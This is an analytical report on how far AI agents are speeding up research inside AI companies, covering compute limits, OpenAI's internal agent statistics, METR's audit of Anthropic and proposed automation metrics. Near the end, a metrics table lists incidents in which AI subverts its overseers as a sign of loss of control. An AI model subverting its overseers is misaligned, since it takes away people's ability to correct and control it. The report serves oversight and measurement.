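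In a September 2026 paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call the earlier findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, using agents in place of extra people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Newer theory hasn't answered the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human research labor but leaves limits on experiments to future work.

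Estimates of σ from other industries mostly fall between about 0.45 and 0.87. The estimate for US manufacturing is about 0.7, and Epoch AI argued that a value this low would end a software-only feedback loop before software became ten times as efficient. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that these figures come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, not by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

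Forethought finds it implausible that unlimited, extremely capable AI researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, so it expects σ in AI research to be between about 0.83 and 1. A σ in that range would have little effect on the early stages of a feedback loop but would slow it down much later. The tenfold figure is a judgment about what such researchers could do, informed by conversations with people in the field, and nobody has measured it.

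### Getting more from the same chips

Running smaller experiments is the most promising way around a shortage of chips. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how, in March 2026, Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model in around two days. Each run took about five minutes on one chip. Roughly 20 of the changes worked together, cutting the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. If each run had taken a day, the same search would have lasted almost two years.

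Small runs also give extra agents something useful to do. Suppose one idea in a hundred improves a full-size model, and a company can afford ten full-size runs. If it picks ten ideas at random, it can expect 0.1 successes. It could instead use the computing power of one full-size run to test 1,000 ideas at a thousandth of the size. If 20 look promising and half of those work at full size, the nine remaining runs yield 4.5 successes on average. Nobody would pay people to code 1,000 ideas for this, but agents could do it cheaply.

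This works only if small runs predict the results of large ones. Researchers already use *scaling laws*, curves fitted to small models that predict how well larger ones will perform. But some improvements show up mainly at scale. The transformer, for instance, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of pretraining methods improves 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Over five years, efficiency would improve about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for the largest, so a company that judged ideas only by small models could miss much of the progress.

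Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion can't happen if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it isn't clear that they have to. Forethought points out that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which σ is zero, though the number of researchers also grew greatly over that period.

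Simulation could replace some experiments outside computing. A sufficiently accurate simulator of Trammell's robot factory would let engineers test many changes at once without rebuilding anything. Simulation helps less in AI research, where experiments already run on computers and an exact simulation would use at least as many chips. The closest equivalent is having a model predict which ideas will work, and researchers still have to test those ideas.

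More efficient code lets the same chips run more experiments. Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent, according to Whitfill and Wu. Much larger gains are possible in some places, but no agent can more than double the speed of code that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency.

More efficient algorithms also don't help with experiments that have to grow with the largest models. If a new method halves the computing power needed for any given result, an AI company can run twice as many experiments of the old size. But it will probably also use the method to train a better model, and experiments on a model of that size will need as much computing power as before.

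Progress might accelerate even if σ is low, because the formula describes a single moment. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* argues that discoveries accumulate, and later ones can build on methods that make the same chips more productive. In the table's terms, K would grow even if the company bought no more chips. How quickly it would grow is unknown and depends largely on whether experiments can stay small.

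For now, companies are also buying much more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. But new capacity takes time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time for Meta's Hyperion data center at four to five years, and for a major upgrade to a chip factory at about two years.

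Slower growth in computing power would probably slow the growth of time horizons. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that halving the growth of computing power would cut the growth of horizons by 45 to 50 percent. Horizons that now double every 3.6 months would then take about seven months to double, as they did before 2025. The estimate assumes that humans do the research, so agents that could do much more with each experiment might make up some of the difference.

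## How much agents speed up research inside AI companies

If longer horizons speed up AI research, the effect should appear first at the companies that build the agents. Their researchers get new models before anyone else, can run them all day, and do work similar to the tasks METR tests. In 2026, OpenAI published two sets of figures on its own research, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

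### OpenAI's research intern

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On September 6, it announced that it had met the goal. By "intern", OpenAI means a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

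The definition of an intern doesn't include a success rate, so a system that finished only one in ten three-day tasks would arguably meet it. People also still choose and define the tasks, so the standard is much lower than Aschenbrenner's for a drop-in worker.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labor. That is about 25 hours of agent time per person per workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time.

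In this figure, an agent that runs for eight hours and fails counts the same as one that succeeds, so it doesn't mean that the agents did the work of three extra people. But agents usually finish a task faster than a person would, so an hour of successful running time can replace several hours of human work.

Use is also very uneven. In August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports spending of up to $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the November median comes to $600,000, though OpenAI presumably pays less than that to run its own models. These sums indicate how much researchers rely on agents but don't measure how much they gain from them.

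OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. This fits the view that people still make most of the research judgments. However, that fraction may understate the agents' part in planning, because a decision takes far fewer words to write than a program.

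Technical support provides more direct evidence that daily work has changed. OpenAI researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal help channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have moved. One team has stopped holding office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Researchers who run experiments were also each running more in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI had far more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

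### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two- to four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

On METR's curve, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 87 percent of three-hour tasks. The 46 percent success rate on OpenAI's own tasks of that length implies a horizon of about two and a half hours, a tenth as long. But the 23 percent success rate in March implies a horizon of about 45 minutes, so the horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubled roughly every four months, close to the 3.6 months that METR reported. Benchmarks may therefore greatly overstate what agents can do for a researcher today and still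 give a fair idea of how fast they are improving.

This comparison depends on how OpenAI measured success and task length. OpenAI said in September that it had an AI agent examine researchers' sessions and classify the outcomes. It counted only tasks whose outcomes it could establish. If failures are harder to recognize in open-ended research than in coding, leaving out the uncertain cases makes the agents look better than they are. The task lengths are also estimates of how long a person would need, not measured times.

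Researchers also decide which tasks to hand over, and their choices can change the success rate even if the agents stay the same. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task: monitoring, at which agents succeed 79 percent of the time, and serving code, at which they succeed 25 percent. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the delegated tasks to half, the overall success rate rises from 30 to 52 percent. At OpenAI, monitoring did become a larger part of what agents do.

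The bias can also go the other way. Researchers who trust their agents more may hand over tasks they would once have kept for themselves, and those are probably harder than other tasks of the same length. OpenAI found that success generally rose at several task lengths between January and July, so a shift toward shorter tasks can't explain the whole trend, though a shift toward easier tasks of the same length still could. Running the March and October models on the same set of past tasks would remove this bias.

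Longer tasks often still need a person. In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that succeeded. OpenAI's categories refer to the time a person would take, although Fortune (2026) describes them as the time the agents took. In most of these successes, the agent assisted with the task rather than automating it. How much time the researcher saved would depend heavily on the kind of intervention, which could be a one-line answer to a question or a new plan for the whole project.

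### Activity, individual speed and overall progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated how much eight times as much code would speed up research. If research always needed the same amount of code per result, eight times the code would mean eight times the research. The gain is smaller if researchers use a lot of extra code because it is now easy to produce. Kwa found that every standard economic model gave more than a twofold speedup from coding agents alone, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. That condition may well not hold. If agents use twice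 as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase in code is equivalent to only a fourfold one. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Even a careful measure of one person's speed can give several answers, because people change what they do when part of their work becomes cheap. METR distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people did before AI, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on experiments and 10 on making charts, and AI makes charts ten times faster. The researcher now spends 35 hours on experiments and 5 on charts, and makes five times as many charts. If the additional charts are worth half as much as the original ones, the three measures come out as follows:

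| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | Last year's 40 hours of work now take 31 | 1.3 times |
| Value | Work worth 40 units is now worth 65 | 1.6 times |
| New tasks | This year's 40 hours of work would have taken 85 by hand | 2.1 times |

A researcher who reports being twice as fast could be right about this year's tasks even though the company gets much less than twice the benefit.

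Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter measure called *serial labor acceleration*. A company has a fourfold acceleration if its AI tools help it as much as having all its technical staff do four hours of work every hour, without AI or any loss of quality. The staff would have to be four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Overall progress would still speed up by less than four times, because experiments and training runs would take as long as before.

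### Why self-reports mislead

The easiest way to measure a speedup is to ask the people who use AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts the gain is that large. The developers in its first trial thought AI had saved them time even though it had slowed them down.

Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. METR's (2026) survey asked separately about speed and about value to the respondent's team or managers. Someone who uses AI to do many small jobs that weren't worth doing before can honestly report a large gain in speed and a small one in value. Value can also rise more than speed if AI helps most with the tasks that matter most.

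Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of what employees thought the model could do. In a May review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. METR said that the sample was too small, that the questions were poorly framed and offered too few possible answers, and that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

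Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". In a survey of ten people, that one mistake would change the result by ten percentage points. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic published only a summary of the results, so outside readers had little chance of noticing the error.

METR also objected to the reasoning, arguing that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, long before it could do the research alone. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on the limits it found in its own tests of the model and on the lack of any report that the model had automated an important field of research.

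Staff estimates have since risen. In the spring, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, though Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that this was a true serial labor acceleration. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic employees were informally reporting a 12-fold gain from internal models. This suggests that newer models help more, but staff could have overestimated the gain both times.

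### A newer model against an older one

In a pilot study, METR gave all participants the same research task and measured results rather than opinions. It assigned the models at random and counted only the time people spent actively working. Participants using Claude Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

Both groups had AI, so this is how much people gained by switching from an older model to a newer one, not how much they gained from AI overall. If Opus 4.6 had already made the participants 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 had slowed them down by a fifth, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.4 times as fast as they would be without AI.

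A 1.8-fold gain between two models released only months apart is large. But a program's speed is easy to check, which favors agents. An agent that reaches the same result sooner also doesn't necessarily achieve 1.8 times as much in eight hours, because each further improvement to a program is usually harder to find than the last.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured the company's overall pace of progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding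 Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this conclusion as the view of most of the METR staff involved.

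The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. How fast the score has risen since October 2025 depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
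| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case adding those models distorts the comparison. Progress was also already fast in the earlier period, which included the first reasoning models. Epoch AI found that these had improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models, so a doubling since then comes on top of an earlier acceleration.

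METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain about this. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, though it thinks other causes contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Mowshowitz notes that the pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any information that wasn't already public, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their content. The people who made the estimate saw more evidence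 than the public can, but were unsure how to interpret it.

### Whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

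Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under twofold, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a true figure above two plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

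METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration has also been crossed. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

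When the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, nobody can say in which month it passed two. A company that has to act when the speedup reaches exactly two can therefore argue for a long time that it hasn't. A rule that applied once the speedup was plausibly above two would be much easier to enforce.

### What a doubling implies for researchers

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that.

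1. Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. If methods used to account for half of progress, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double.
2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. If the two are equally important and σ is 1, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Improving methods three times as fast then takes nine times the labor. Allowing for a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates four to nine times.
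3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so it takes more and more labor to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the gain needed today at about ten times.

A tenfold gain here means a tenfold serial labor acceleration, in which Anthropic's researchers would do in a day what would otherwise take them ten. The company probably couldn't have achieved this however many people it hired.

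The result is very sensitive to METR's uncertainty. The table below applies Cotra's first two steps to METR's range, giving AI credit for 80 percent of the acceleration and assuming that methods used to account for half of progress:

| Overall pace compared with before | How much faster AI makes methods improve | Research labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 2 times | 2.6 times | 7 times |
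| 3 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate matches the 12-fold gain that employees report. The match adds little support for the estimate, because the calculation could have supported almost any figure from 2 to 18 and the employees' reports are weak evidence.

The middle row bears on whether a shortage of computing power will limit research. If σ were 0.5, even unlimited labor could only double the pace of discovery, so AI couldn't have made it 2.6 times as fast. If σ were 0.7, that speedup would have been possible but would have required about 13.5 times the labor instead of 7. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the pace of progress has roughly doubled without a severe shortage of computing power for experiments, which counts against the strongest claims about such limits. But the limits could still appear later, and some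 methods may be discoverable only with larger training runs.

Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before METR's assessment. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. A fairly small improvement in the models increased research labor more than he expected, which makes the feedback loop look stronger. But whether the loop can sustain itself on a fixed supply of chips depends on how much harder discoveries become, and a single year of faster progress is weak evidence about that.

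### What companies could measure instead

Better measurements could narrow these uncertainties. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of metrics that companies, governments and independent researchers could track:

| Metric | What it could help reveal |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether companies are replacing labor with computing power |
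| How researchers spend their time | Which work agents have taken over, and whether people now mostly check results |
| Randomized comparisons of people and AI | How much AI contributes, without relying on opinion |
| Staff surveys and research tests that separate safety work from other work | Whether safety research is speeding up as much as the rest |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | How much judgment companies have handed over |
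| Later reviews of work that people had approved | How many of AI's errors got past them |
| Incidents in which AI subverts its overseers | Whether more automation brings more loss of control |

The researchers also suggest tracking staff numbers, how companies divide their computing power, and what permissions their agents have. They stress that no single metric is reliable. For example, capital's share of spending could rise because agents are replacing researchers or because a company is building larger models. But it would be a clear warning if a company used AI for more of its important decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI's work.

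Companies have started to publish some of this information. OpenAI's November report compares the company's spending on agents with its labor costs and examines how researchers divide their time. Later reviews of approved work would take the most effort of the oversight metrics, because someone has to check old experiments and code for mistakes. They would also help show how reliable success rates are, since a faulty experiment can count as a success if nobody notices the fault.

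Some of the metrics would reveal commercial secrets, so Chan and colleagues recommend that companies share them confidentially with outside auditors or with governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals. METR's work at Anthropic already resembles such an audit, except that Anthropic invited METR and decided which evidence the public could see.
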